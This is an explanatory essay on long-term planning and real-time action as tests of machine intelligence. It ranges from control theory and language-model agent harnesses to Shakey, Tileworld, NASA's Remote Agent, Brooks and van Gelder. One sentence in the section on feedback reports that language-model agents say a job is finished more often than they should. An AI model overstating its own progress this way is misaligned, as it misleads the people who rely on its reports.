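# Long-term planning and acting in real time as tests of machine intelligence

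## What it means to act over time

Acting over time means taking many actions toward one goal in a world that may change between actions. Driving across a city and running a shop are examples. In most tests of machine intelligence, a program has instead answered a question and an examiner has marked the answer. Some researchers hold that a machine is intelligent only if it can act in a changing world, take in the results and pursue a goal for days or weeks, which these tests don't measure. Others reply that a machine that solves hard problems in a single answer is already intelligent, and that endurance and speed are separate qualities. The dispute matters in practice because companies now run language models, which are programs that produce text, as agents. The model operates software or sends messages, reads the results and acts again, sometimes for days.

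"Temporal embedding", one name for what the question-and-answer tests omit, has no settled definition. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) gave the word "embedded" a formal use in a measure of intelligence that they meant to be more realistic than earlier ones. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) defines an agent as something that senses and interacts continuously through a loop of perception and action. But the condition it sets for intelligence is grounding, a mechanism that gives symbols a meaning consistent with the outside world, and that condition does not include speed. *Engagement Process* (2026) addresses timing directly, arguing that models which divide an agent's life into fixed steps tend to hide deliberation time, interruptions and late replies from tools.

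These uses involve five abilities that a system can have separately: using feedback, revising plans, keeping a goal, learning while acting, and acting in real time.

### Five abilities

A thermostat uses feedback but has no plan. It switches the heating on or off according to the temperature, which its own earlier switching helped to produce. A driver who finds a bridge closed and works out another route is replanning, which means replacing or repairing a plan while carrying it out. If the driver also marks the closure on the map so that tomorrow's route avoids the bridge, that is learning during action.

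*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI systems predict their surroundings, draws much the same line between replanning and learning. An agent may compare courses of action using its existing model of the world. It needs to revise that model when its predictions keep failing in ways that no new plan within that model can fix. For a language model, lasting learning of this kind usually means changing its weights, the numbers set during training, while people are using it.

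A driver can reroute flawlessly all day and still arrive in the wrong town, so keeping a goal is a separate ability from rerouting. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, uses "coherence" for actions that stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan toward it. Goal drift is the gradual departure from an assigned goal without an instruction to change it.

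Chess by post and chess with three minutes on the clock require the same feedback and replanning, but slow thinking is a disadvantage only in the fast game. An agent is temporally embedded in the strict sense when, like the fast player, it has to sense, think and act while the world keeps changing. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents the two conditions as short programs. In a synchronous environment, the program shows the agent the current state, waits however long it takes for an action, and only then computes the next state. In a real-time environment, the next state comes after a fixed interval whether or not the agent has finished. If no action is ready, the program uses an empty one to compute the next state.

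They then trained a small language model on the video games Frogger and Snake. They measured the interval in tokens, the word fragments a model produces one after another, so hardware speed made no difference. A model trained only in games that waited lost at least 97% of its reward when the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50. The same model, trained with their real-time methods, lost 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31% on an unfamiliar one. A version that acted without reasoning scored consistently low at every speed, so acting quickly is not enough either. Two arcade games and one small model are a narrow base for generalising. Still, both reasoning models started from the same weights and learned the same games, and skill learned in games that waited carried over very poorly to real-time play.

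### A cart with and without correction

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines, has a precise way of stating what feedback is worth. Take a cart that has to stop at a series of marks 10 cm apart. Its position changes according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where x(t) is the position after t steps, u(t) is the movement that the controller chooses, and w(t) is a random error, from slipping wheels for instance. The errors average zero, do not depend on one another and have a standard deviation of 1 cm, so that most of them are smaller than that.

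An open-loop plan fixes every movement in advance, with no adjustment for the results. Here the plan is to move 10 cm at each step. After n steps the cart is off by the sum of n random errors, which partly cancel because some push it forward and some back. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the total error has a standard deviation of √n cm. The typical error is about 10 cm after 100 steps and about 1 m after 10,000.

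In closed-loop action the controller chooses each step after observing what the earlier steps did. Let r(t+1) be the position of the next mark. The controller reads x(t) and sets u(t) = r(t+1) − x(t). Substituting this into the equation gives

x(t+1) = r(t+1) + w(t)

and every earlier error has dropped out. The cart misses each mark by about 1 cm, at step 100 and equally at step 10,000.

If w(t) is set to zero, so that nothing is random, the fixed list of movements lands the cart on every mark and feedback adds nothing. A lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* states the general rule: "In deterministic problems open loop is as good as closed loop." The rule assumes that the planner's model of the cart is right. If the wheels cover 1% less ground than the planner believes, the fixed plan is 10 cm short after 100 steps and 10 m short after 10,000. This is far worse than random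 slipping, because the errors are all in the same direction. The controller that reads its position stays within about 1 mm of each mark. The value of feedback therefore depends on uncertainty, which can come from a wrong belief about the world as well as from chance. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* shows that each bit of information a controller gathers can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what open-loop control could remove.

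The formula for u(t) is a simple case of a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, as opposed to a fixed list of actions. Policies can do more than cancel errors. The MIT lecture uses a two-game chess match in which a player can choose a bold style, which wins or loses, or a timid one, which draws or loses. Suppose bold play wins 45% of games, timid play draws 90%, and a tied match goes to one deciding game that the player must play boldly. No sequence of styles chosen beforehand wins the match more than about 43% of the time. The policy "play timidly only when ahead" wins about 54%. The player is the favourite in the match despite being the weaker side in every game, only because they check the score before choosing a style. One could write out such a policy in advance as a list of instructions for every contingency, but for most real tasks the list would be far too long.

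### How a language-model agent runs

A language-model agent is a model that software, called the harness, runs in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, a programming agent from OpenAI. The harness sends the model a text containing the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the text and calls the model again. This repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user. Each call can therefore use the results of all earlier actions, which makes the agent a closed-loop system, at least as long as its tools return something informative.

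In Codex, the harness sends the whole conversation so far with every request, because the model retains nothing from the previous call. The model computes nothing between calls, though the harness and tools may be running and the rest of the world may be changing. OpenAI has reduced this idle time with GPT-6, which can keep reasoning or call other tools while one tool is still running, but it still computes nothing after a call ends until the harness makes another.

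A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including its own output. Anthropic's guide *Context windows* compares it to a working memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one of a million. Long jobs fill even these windows, so harnesses compress the text. In the procedure that Anthropic's *Compaction* describes, once the text passes a set length, the system summarizes the conversation, drops the messages that came before the summary, and lets the model continue from there. A milder measure is to delete old tool results that the agent could fetch again, while keeping a record of the calls.

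Compression loses details, and nobody can be sure beforehand which ones a later step will need. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026), a practitioner's account of current designs, describes how a harness summarises even the original goal, then summarises the summary, until the agent is working from a blurred version of what its user asked for.

The usual remedy is external memory: notes, files or databases that the agent writes and later reads back. In the simplest design that Osmani describes, known as the Ralph loop, a short script picks the next unfinished task from a list, calls the agent with that task and any saved notes, runs tests, records what happened in a progress file and repeats. The model starts each round with a fresh context, so the project's state is kept in the files. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a more elaborate version, in which a log outside the context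 window records every event. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last entry. The agent can also look up details in the log that a summary left out.

An agent with a job lasting weeks also needs a timer to start it up again. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a user can have a prompt run at a fixed interval or let the model pick a delay of between one minute and one hour, depending on what it found last time. The prompt runs only between turns. If several runs come due while the agent is busy, it makes one run afterwards and skips the rest. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, part of the documentation for a program that runs personal agents, describes a default check every 30 minutes, with a private page of notes added to the prompt. On that schedule, if a customer complains one minute after a check, the model can't react for another 29 minutes. Harnesses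 can shorten the wait with a background script that passes new events to the model as they occur.

An agent's running time does not measure how much it has achieved. An agent that wakes twice a day for a month may have done only an hour's work. The time an agent takes to do a task is also a separate measure from the time a person would need to do it.

### Four questions

Four questions make it possible to compare systems as unlike as an early robot and a business in the hands of a language model.

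The value of feedback depends on how soon it arrives and how reliable it is. If each position reading reaches the cart's controller 99 steps late, the errors of the last 100 steps are always uncorrected, and the cart stays about 10 cm off however well the controller uses the reading. If the readings are prompt but wrong by 20 cm on average, a controller that relies on them fully will miss by about 20 cm, which for the first few hundred steps is worse than using no readings. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) notes that the best closed-loop strategy never has a higher expected cost than the best open-loop one, but the best closed-loop strategy gives a poor reading little weight. Language-model agents often get unreliable feedback from their own judgment. Osmani reports that models asked whether a job is finished say yes more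 often than they should.

A computer screen may change while an agent is thinking. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent observed but is no longer valid when the agent sends it. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), one agent succeeded in 96% of trials when its chance to respond stayed fixed, but in only 29% when the same evidence arrived at the same moments and the chance to respond kept moving. In a task where the agent had to click on a drifting balloon, it knew what to do but aimed at an out-of-date position. Locating the balloon on a fresh image just before the click raised success from 0% to 100%.

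Many environments change slowly enough that this doesn't matter. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) sorted 76 test scenarios by how fast they change: 29 were nearly static (such as published regulations), 25 changed occasionally (such as reservations), and 22 could change within seconds or minutes (such as stock markets).

Test designers have to decide whether a test runs on wall-clock time, which is real time, or simulated time, which advances only when the agent acts or ends a turn. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which places an agent in a simulated organisation, advances its clock by 30 simulated seconds per turn, so the agent still faces deadlines but a faster model gains no advantage. It contrasts this with Gaia2, a test in which time passes while the model produces text. Removing that delay in Gaia2 raised one model's score on time-sensitive scenarios from 0% to 34.4%. A model can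 therefore score zero on such a test even if it can do a fair share of the tasks when its speed is not counted.

An agent's memory may be in the context window, in external files or in the weights. Chen and colleagues point out that a large window does not guarantee lasting memory, since every session may start empty, and that a harness can take a model through a long task with a small window if it summarises aggressively. They also find that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so it is hard to tell how much of a long run is due to the model and how much to the harness. The harness's contribution also changes between model generations. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as its context limit approached, and its engineers added resets to the harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early, so the resets were no longer needed.

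Agents differ in what corrects them when they go wrong. The cart's controller corrects itself. A programming agent may have a test suite that rejects faulty code, a second model that evaluates the first one's work, or a person who reads the result before anyone uses it. The source of correction affects what an agent's success is evidence of. If an agent stays on course for a week because an engineer corrected it every evening, the week is evidence that the agent and the engineer can keep to a goal together. The longest the agent stayed on course alone was a day.

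## Early systems that revised their plans while acting

Around 1970, the robot Shakey revised its plans while acting, in rooms where almost nothing moved unless the robot moved it. Tileworld, a simulated grid from 1990, let researchers measure how much an agent's performance suffered when the world changed while it was thinking. In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent planned and acted aboard a spacecraft in flight.

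### How Shakey made a plan

Shakey was a battery-powered robot on wheels at the Stanford Research Institute in California. It communicated by radio with a PDP-10 computer, and it had touch sensors, a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes. By 1972 its surroundings had seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes about two feet high.

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) introduced Shakey's planning program of the same name. The program describes the world in logical statements, such as INROOM(ROBOT, R1) for "the robot is in room 1". Describing the state of Shakey's rooms typically took about 160 statements. Each action has preconditions that must be true before the robot can carry it out, and lists of the statements it makes false and those it makes true. To push a box through a door, for instance, the robot has to be in the same room as the box, and the door has to lead to the next room.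 The push makes the statements about the old locations of the box and robot false and those about their new locations true.

STRIPS works backward from the goal. In an example from *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal is already true, and fails. It then searches for an action that would make it true and finds "push the box through the door into room 1". This requires the robot to be in room 2, which becomes a new goal. "Go through the door into room 2" would achieve it, and the robot can do that immediately. The finished plan is to go through the door and push the box back through it.

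Nothing in this plan depends on what the robot will observe, so it is open-loop. Fikes and colleagues note that when a real machine carries it out, an action may not have its intended effect, the sensors may be wrong, and mechanical errors may occur. Making a new plan after every action would solve many of these problems, but they rejected this as too slow. A four-action plan took about three minutes to prepare, and a seven-action plan took 14.

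### How Shakey recovered from surprises

The cheaper solution was PLANEX, a program that carries out a STRIPS plan and checks before each action which part of the plan is still needed. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains how it does this. For each step i of an n-step plan, PLANEX works out a set of statements K(i), called a kernel, that have to be true if the plan is to succeed from that step on. The last kernel, K(n+1), is the goal itself. The others follow from it in reverse order:

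K(i) = P(i) ∪ (K(i+1) − A(i))

Here P(i) is the set of preconditions of step i, and A(i) is the set of statements that step i makes true. The robot can start at step i if that step is possible and everything that matters later is already true or the step will make it true.

Before every action, PLANEX tests the kernels from the goal backward and carries out the step that belongs to the latest true kernel in the plan. A shortened version of Fikes's example has three steps: go to box 1, push it next to box 2, and go to room 2. The kernels below leave out facts that never change.

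| Kernel | What has to be true | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (goal) | Box 1 is next to box 2; the robot is in room 2 | Stops |
| 3 | Box 1 is next to box 2; the robot is in room 1; the door is open | Goes to room 2 |
| 2 | The robot is next to box 1; the robot and both boxes are in room 1; the door is open | Pushes box 1 to box 2 |
| 1 | The robot and both boxes are in room 1; the door is open | Goes to box 1 |

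Suppose box 1 is already next to box 2, but the computer's model places it elsewhere in the room and omits another box that is standing in the way. According to the model, only kernel 1 is true, so the robot sets off for box 1. It bumps into the unknown box, backs away, takes a picture and adds the obstacle to the model. Kernel 1 is still the only true one, so the robot repeats the failed step, this time by a route around the obstacle. It arrives where the model places box 1 and touches nothing. After another picture, the program corrects the position of box 1 in the model. This makes kernel 3 true, so the robot skips the push and leaves for room 2.

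If the robot then finds the door closed, kernels 1, 2 and 3 become false, and the goal is still unmet. Since no kernel is true, PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan, giving it every kernel as a possible target because one or two extra actions are often enough to get back to the old plan. In Fikes's example, the new plan takes the robot through a third room.

Testing the kernels could be slow because each test required a logical proof. PLANEX saved time by storing all the kernels in one triangular table, with a row and a column for each action. The entry in row i and column j lists the statements that action j makes true and action i needs. An extra column holds facts that were true from the start, and an extra row holds what the goal needs. Each kernel is a rectangular block of this table. The blocks overlap, so one false statement can rule out several kernels at once, as the closed door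 rules out three.

The 1972 version of the system could also reuse plans. It replaced the names of particular rooms and boxes with variables, so that a plan for one door became a plan for any suitable door. In one experiment with the real robot, a box blocked the door between the second and third rooms of its route. PLANEX found another way to fill in the variables of the same plan and sent the robot through a fourth room. Stored plans also made planning faster, which was a lasting but narrow kind of learning. The time for one problem fell from almost ten minutes to four, and STRIPS found an 11-step plan that it could not find without them. A recent blog post that borrows the title *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* reports that two of the method's ideas helped in learning policies that beat the state of the art in planning.

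Shakey could not learn that one of its actions didn't work. Fikes and colleagues described this as an open problem. They said the system should change an action's description if the action consistently failed to have the effects described, but they had no method for doing this. PLANEX did not count failed attempts either. If a push failed without changing anything in the model, PLANEX would choose the same push again, and could repeat it indefinitely.

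Shakey also needed its surroundings to stay unchanged while it planned. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described the plans of the time as sequences of actions by single robots "to achieve single goals in static environments". If someone had moved a box while STRIPS was planning, the plan would have been out of date before the robot moved, and the system would have noticed only when the robot encountered the change. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later included this dependence in his criticism of Shakey. The approach was still influential. In a retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson note that research on automatic planning concentrated on this simple form of the problem for many years.

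### Why a plan should resist revision

If the world changes quickly, an agent can fail by replanning too often or too rarely. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) argued that intentions are parts of larger, incomplete plans that guide people's further reasoning. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this theory into a design for artificial agents.

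Their argument starts from the fact that thinking takes time. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in a way that undermines its starting assumptions. An agent therefore can't weigh every possible action at every moment, and a plan spares it from having to. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting only has to work out how to get there on time. They can dismiss anything that would make them miss it, and they can make other arrangements on the assumption that they will be there. They lose these advantages if they reopen the decision every few minutes, so a useful plan has to be fairly stable. It should also be incomplete, because the details of distant steps will often have to change.

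An agent that never reopened a plan would miss important changes. The design therefore has a filter that discards options incompatible with the current plan, and an override that lets some through. An agent is "cautious" when an incompatible option makes it reconsider its plan, and "bold" when it keeps to it.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the choice with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot sent to replace the picture tube of a faulty computer terminal. When Rosie arrives, it finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering the plan is worthwhile here, because turning a knob is far easier than fitting a new tube. But reconsidering can be a mistake even when it leads to a better plan. In another case, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie makes a complicated comparison of repair and replacement, and correctly concludes that repair is slightly better. The comparison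 takes more time than the better choice saves, so Rosie should have fitted the new tube without considering repair.

Bratman and colleagues argue that no design can guarantee that an agent will reconsider its plan only when doing so is worth the time. If an agent could always tell in advance that deliberation would favour the new option, it could adopt that option without deliberating. Designers can therefore only choose which mistakes to risk. For example, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever an alternative to replacing an expensive tube turns up, but stick to its plan if the only question is which of two similar tubes to use.

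In a later paper, Bratman conjectured that a purely "two-tier" standard may be appropriate for artificial planners, though not for reflective people. Under this standard, a designer judges general habits of reconsidering plans by their consequences, and judges single decisions by whether they follow a good habit. Experiments can test which habits have good consequences.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

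Martha Pollack, who co-wrote the 1988 paper, and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990 for such experiments. An agent on a grid earns points by moving tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear at rates the researcher sets. Time is simulated, but unlike in many later tests, it doesn't stop while the agent thinks. The agent takes one clock tick to move one square.

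A simplified calculation shows why both the speed of the world and the cost of thinking matter. Suppose that the agent is carrying a tile to a hole 20 squares away, and that the hole has a fixed chance p of vanishing in each tick. A bold agent walks all 20 squares without checking. It fills the hole with probability (1−p)^20, and then starts on another one 20 squares away. A cautious agent checks after every square, which costs c ticks each time, and turns to a new hole, again 20 squares away, as soon as it finds the old one gone. If s = (1−p)^(1+c) is the chance that the hole survives one step and one check, the average numbers of holes filled per tick are

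bold: (1−p)^20 / 20

cautious: s^20 (1−s) / [(1+c)(1−s^20)]

The table gives the results per 1,000 ticks.

| Chance per tick that the hole vanishes | Bold | Cautious, a check costs 1 tick | Cautious, a check costs 0.1 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | 20 | 40 |
| 10% | 6 | 1.4 | 11 |

If a check takes as long as a step, the cautious agent loses in both worlds, and by more in the fast one, because so many holes vanish while it checks. If a check takes a tenth as long, it roughly ties in the slow world and fills almost twice as many holes as the other agent in the fast one, because it wastes few steps on holes that no longer exist.

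In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finished the current plan before considering another, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They measured each agent's effectiveness, the points it earned as a share of the points available. Thinking too long lowered an agent's score, and some formal definitions of intelligence also penalize thinking time. Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, while cautious agents did better when the world changed fast and planning took little time.

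In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. Its agents had more to think about because they also had to buy fuel and build stockpiles, and they earned more for tiles that matched the shape of a hole. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment to the current plan in worlds with 11 rates of change. Each combination ran 51 times, for 80,000 ticks a run. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it perceived, and the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

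The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The gap was "not enormous", but it was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates, and largest at intermediate ones. When little is happening, an agent has time to think about everything, so it gains little by thinking less. As the pace increases, it has more options to consider and less time for each, so commitment becomes more valuable. At still higher speeds, agents fail at most of their tasks whatever they do, so a missed opportunity matters more and the advantage of commitment shrinks.

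Kinny and Georgeff found conditions in which the cautious agent did best, but Pollack found none. This may be because Pollack's agents used the filter from the 1988 design, with its override for important options, so even a strongly committed agent could react to some changes. The two sets of experiments also differed in their tasks and in how much time thinking took. Pollack emphasises that Tileworld is deliberately artificial, and the best degree of commitment there may not be the best elsewhere. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that more frequent replanning always helps an agent in a changing world.

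### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Deep Space 1 was a NASA probe for testing new technology, including an ion engine. Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft long lists of timed commands. The probe's Remote Agent software could instead accept goals for a whole period, such as photographing certain asteroids during the next week while running the engine 90% of the time. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues describe the software's three main parts in *Remote Agent Experiment*.

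The planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks. It started with an incomplete plan and added constraints from a model of the spacecraft, such as keeping the camera pointed at an asteroid while photographing it. When it couldn't satisfy the constraints, it went back and changed an earlier choice. STRIPS only had to put actions in order, but this planner had to coordinate activities that took time and happened simultaneously.

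A program called the executive carried out the plan. It broke each task down into commands while the plan was running, and it treated a goal as a state to maintain for a certain time. This made its action within the plan closed-loop. If the goal was to keep a device on between two times and the device went off, the executive did what was needed to turn it back on.

Livingstone, a diagnosis program, inferred the state of each component. It tracked the commands that the executive sent and compared the sensor readings with models of how working and broken components behave. It kept only those combinations of working and broken parts that were consistent with the readings, which allowed it to infer the state of parts that no sensor measured directly. If something had failed, it used the same models to search for a repair or a workaround.

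Minor faults did not interrupt the Remote Agent's plan. After a serious fault, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe, idle state while the planner made a new plan. Events continued while it did so, but a slow decision was much less dangerous in the safe state. The Remote Agent could create some of the stability it needed for planning, whereas Shakey had depended on surroundings that happened to be still.

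The experiment began at 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999. According to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999), the Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for nearly a day and handled a simulated instrument failure. At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the ground team saw that the Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine when it should have. Parts of the program were still running, but the part that issued commands had stopped.

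The cause was a deadlock, in which processes that run side by side wait for each other and none can continue. Such errors may appear only when events happen in a particular order, so ordinary tests often miss them. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports that researchers had examined an early version of the program with SPIN, a tool that systematically explores the possible orders of events, and had found five errors of this general type. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. After the deadlock in flight, researchers isolated the suspicious code, modeled it and reproduced the error. It had the same structure as one that SPIN had exposed two years earlier.

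Livingstone could not have diagnosed this fault, because its models described the spacecraft's hardware and the fault was in the Remote Agent's software. People noticed it, found a way around it and wrote a new set of goals for a second run on Friday. SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* reports that this run covered all remaining objectives and included three more simulated failures. The Remote Agent reactivated a failed electronics unit. It also recognised that a suspicious reading came from a broken sensor and not from the device it was monitoring. When a small thruster was stuck off, it switched to a different set of thrusters, as SpaceDaily describes in another article.

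*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a statement from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission with NASA's Ames Research Center, called the experiment a complete success by its own criteria. Bernard and colleagues agree, though they mention "a couple of bugs". But the objectives they list, such as replanning after a failure, include no minimum period without human help. The experiment took place over five days, and the first run needed human help within 20 hours.

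The Remote Agent had most of the abilities that acting over time involves. It used feedback, replanned and kept to its goals while a real spacecraft was in flight with its engine running. But it was a narrow program. It controlled only some of the spacecraft's systems, and its reasoning methods could not work without models that engineers had written. Another mission would have needed new models to use the same methods. A system can therefore act toward a goal in real time without having general intelligence.

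The Remote Agent's team had chosen the faults and rehearsed the scenarios on the ground, so one could object that the task was too easy to count as a test of intelligence. A harder test would include faults that the designers had not foreseen, or require the program to correct its own models. These changes would test breadth and learning, which are different from endurance and speed. The objection also leaves open whether a machine could be intelligent without being able to act in real time.

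## The argument that intelligence works in real time

Two well-known arguments from the 1990s suggest that intelligence works in real time. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, based his on robots that reacted quickly and planned very little. The philosopher Tim van Gelder based his on a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. Critics replied that quick reactions don't help with things that are far away or haven't happened yet, and long-term plans are mostly about such things.

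### Brooks's robots

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, criticised the design of Shakey and similar robots, in which a planner worked inside a model of the world and could ignore the world itself. These robots were slow even in surroundings that hardly changed, and they spent most of their computing time on perception and on building the model. The researchers seem to have assumed that they could move on to changing surroundings later, but nobody extended any of the early systems in this way. One of them, the Stanford Cart, failed because the sun moved during its long runs, and the shifting shadows confused its estimate of its own position.

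Brooks's first alternative was Allen, a wheeled robot with a ring of sonar sensors, which measure distance by echo. Allen's control program had three layers. Each added a behaviour to the ones below it, and the lower layers could work without the higher ones.

The lowest layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated every echo as a push away from the object, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. If there is a wall 1 m to the left and another 2 m to the right, the left wall pushes with a strength of 1, in arbitrary units, and the right wall with 1/4. Allen moves right until the two pushes roughly cancel, then stays there. If a visitor comes up to half a metre behind it, the visitor pushes with a strength of 4, and Allen moves away. A separate reflex stopped the robot when something was directly in front of it.

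The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it picked a random direction, added the pushes from nearby objects, and sent the motors the result in place of the lowest layer's command. The third layer made Allen explore. It looked for a distant place and replaced the random direction with a heading toward it. If a chair was in the way, the pushes steered Allen around it and off its heading. The exploring layer had no information about the chair, but it measured how far and in which direction the robot had actually moved, and issued a corrected heading.

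Allen had no map of the room, so it had nothing to update if someone moved the chair. The next echo came from the chair's new position. Brooks's other 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, describes this as using the world as its own model. Herbert, a later robot that collected drink cans in offices, closed its hand whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. If a person handed it a can, the arm would draw back as if Herbert had found the can itself.

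Brooks rejected the traditional kinds of representation and explicitly stored goals, but not all internal representation. Readers often missed this distinction, and a historical study also titled *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his correction: "There can, however, be representations which are partial models of the world."

Brooks's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most of what people do is routine activity in a changing world, and little of it is planning or problem-solving.
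2. Routine activity has to keep up with the world. A robot that first builds a complete model and then plans inside it is too slow, and its model is never really complete.
3. Robots made of simple layers can keep up without such a model.
4. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that move and react well than to get from those animals to people who reason and write. Moving and reacting are therefore probably the harder part, and reasoning is built on them.

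Conclusion: researchers should start with complete robots that act in the real world, and add more advanced abilities step by step.

Allen and Herbert are good evidence that a machine can get around a busy office without a full model of it. The evolutionary premise is more doubtful. Algebra was not a target of natural selection, so the date it appeared is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a machine that does it. Brooks himself warns that evolution patched animals together from earlier systems and may have produced poor solutions.

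The conclusion is also about the order in which to do research. Brooks declined to define intelligence and accepted "the sort of stuff that humans do, pretty much all the time". By that description, walking through a crowd is a better example of intelligence than proving a theorem, but both qualify. To conclude that no machine can be intelligent without acting in real time, we would also have to assume that nobody can build a reasoning machine any other way.

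Brooks was unimpressed by robots that combined a fast reactive system with a slower planner. He thought this combination only postponed the planner's limitations slightly. But the Remote Agent, which flew eight years later, had a similar division between its planner and its executive, and it replanned successfully in flight.

### Van Gelder's governor

Van Gelder's *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) starts from the problem of keeping a steam engine turning at a constant speed while the steam pressure and the load keep changing. A computing device could do this in a loop. It would measure the engine's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed and then how far to turn the valve, and turn it.

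James Watt solved the problem without calculation. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (Bechtel, 1998) describes how his governor works. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine is too slow, the arms drop and the valve opens.

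The angle θ between the arms and the vertical changes according to

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left side is the acceleration of the angle. The first term on the right is the outward swing caused by the rotation, where ω is the speed of the engine and n is a gearing constant, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The second is the pull of gravity, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the arms. The third is friction at the hinges, which opposes the arms' movement and grows with their speed; r is a constant.

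If the engine keeps a steady speed and the arms stay at a constant angle, the acceleration and the friction are both zero. For arms that are swung out, the equation then reduces to cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). Arms 30 cm long settle at about 34° when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, and at about 53° when it makes 70. But the engine's speed rarely stays the same for long, because it depends on the valve, which depends on the arms' angle. The arms and the engine therefore influence each other continuously and at the same time.

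In this system the timing is part of the solution. If there is too little friction, the arms overshoot, the valve opens and closes too far, and the engine keeps speeding up and slowing down. The loop of the computing device, in contrast, specifies only the order of the steps. A device that paused for an hour between measuring the speed and turning the valve would still be following the same list of instructions, although the engine might have wrecked itself in the meantime. Van Gelder thinks that minds are more like Watt's governor than like the computing device. His argument can be put as follows:

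1. To describe a mind as a computer is to specify the order of its operations and leave open how long they take.
2. In real thinking and acting, how fast things happen affects what happens.
3. Systems like the governor, which change continuously and whose parts influence each other all the time, have their timing built in.

Conclusion: minds are better understood as systems of this kind than as computers, and timing belongs to cognition itself.

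Van Gelder presents this as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment. One of his examples is Scott Kelso's work on finger movements. At a slow pace, people can wag their two index fingers either in mirror image or in parallel. As they speed up, the parallel movement becomes unstable, until they can only move their fingers in mirror image. When they slow down again, they can't return to the parallel movement until they reach a speed somewhat below the one at which it broke down. A single equation for the relation between the two fingers predicts all of these effects, but a list of instructions such as "left finger left, right finger left" doesn't predict any of them.

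Decisions may work in a similar way. In a model by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Jim Townsend, preferences for the options rise and fall as a person's attention moves between possible gains and losses, and the person chooses when one preference crosses a threshold. The model therefore accounts for both how long a decision takes and which option the person chooses.

These examples support the claim that timing affects human thought, but they don't show that a computer can't get the timing right. An engineer can add deadlines to the computing governor's instructions. A governor that makes a hundred corrections a second makes about 86 during a single turn of a spindle running at 70 turns a minute, and the gaps between them will hardly affect the engine. Whether the governor works depends on how fast it is compared with the engine.

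### Does the governor represent anything?

Van Gelder also argued that Watt's governor contains no representations, meaning internal states that stand in for something else. He called it misleading to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, and pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations.

Bechtel replies that it doesn't matter whether these explanations use the word "representation". On his account, a state represents something if another part of the system uses the state because it carries information about that thing, or has the function of carrying it. Certain cells in a frog's eye fire when a small dark blob moves past, and the frog uses this to catch insects, so the cells represent insects. In the governor, the valve uses the angle of the arms, which carries information about the speed of the flywheel. Van Gelder's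 own explanation of the governor relies on this relation.

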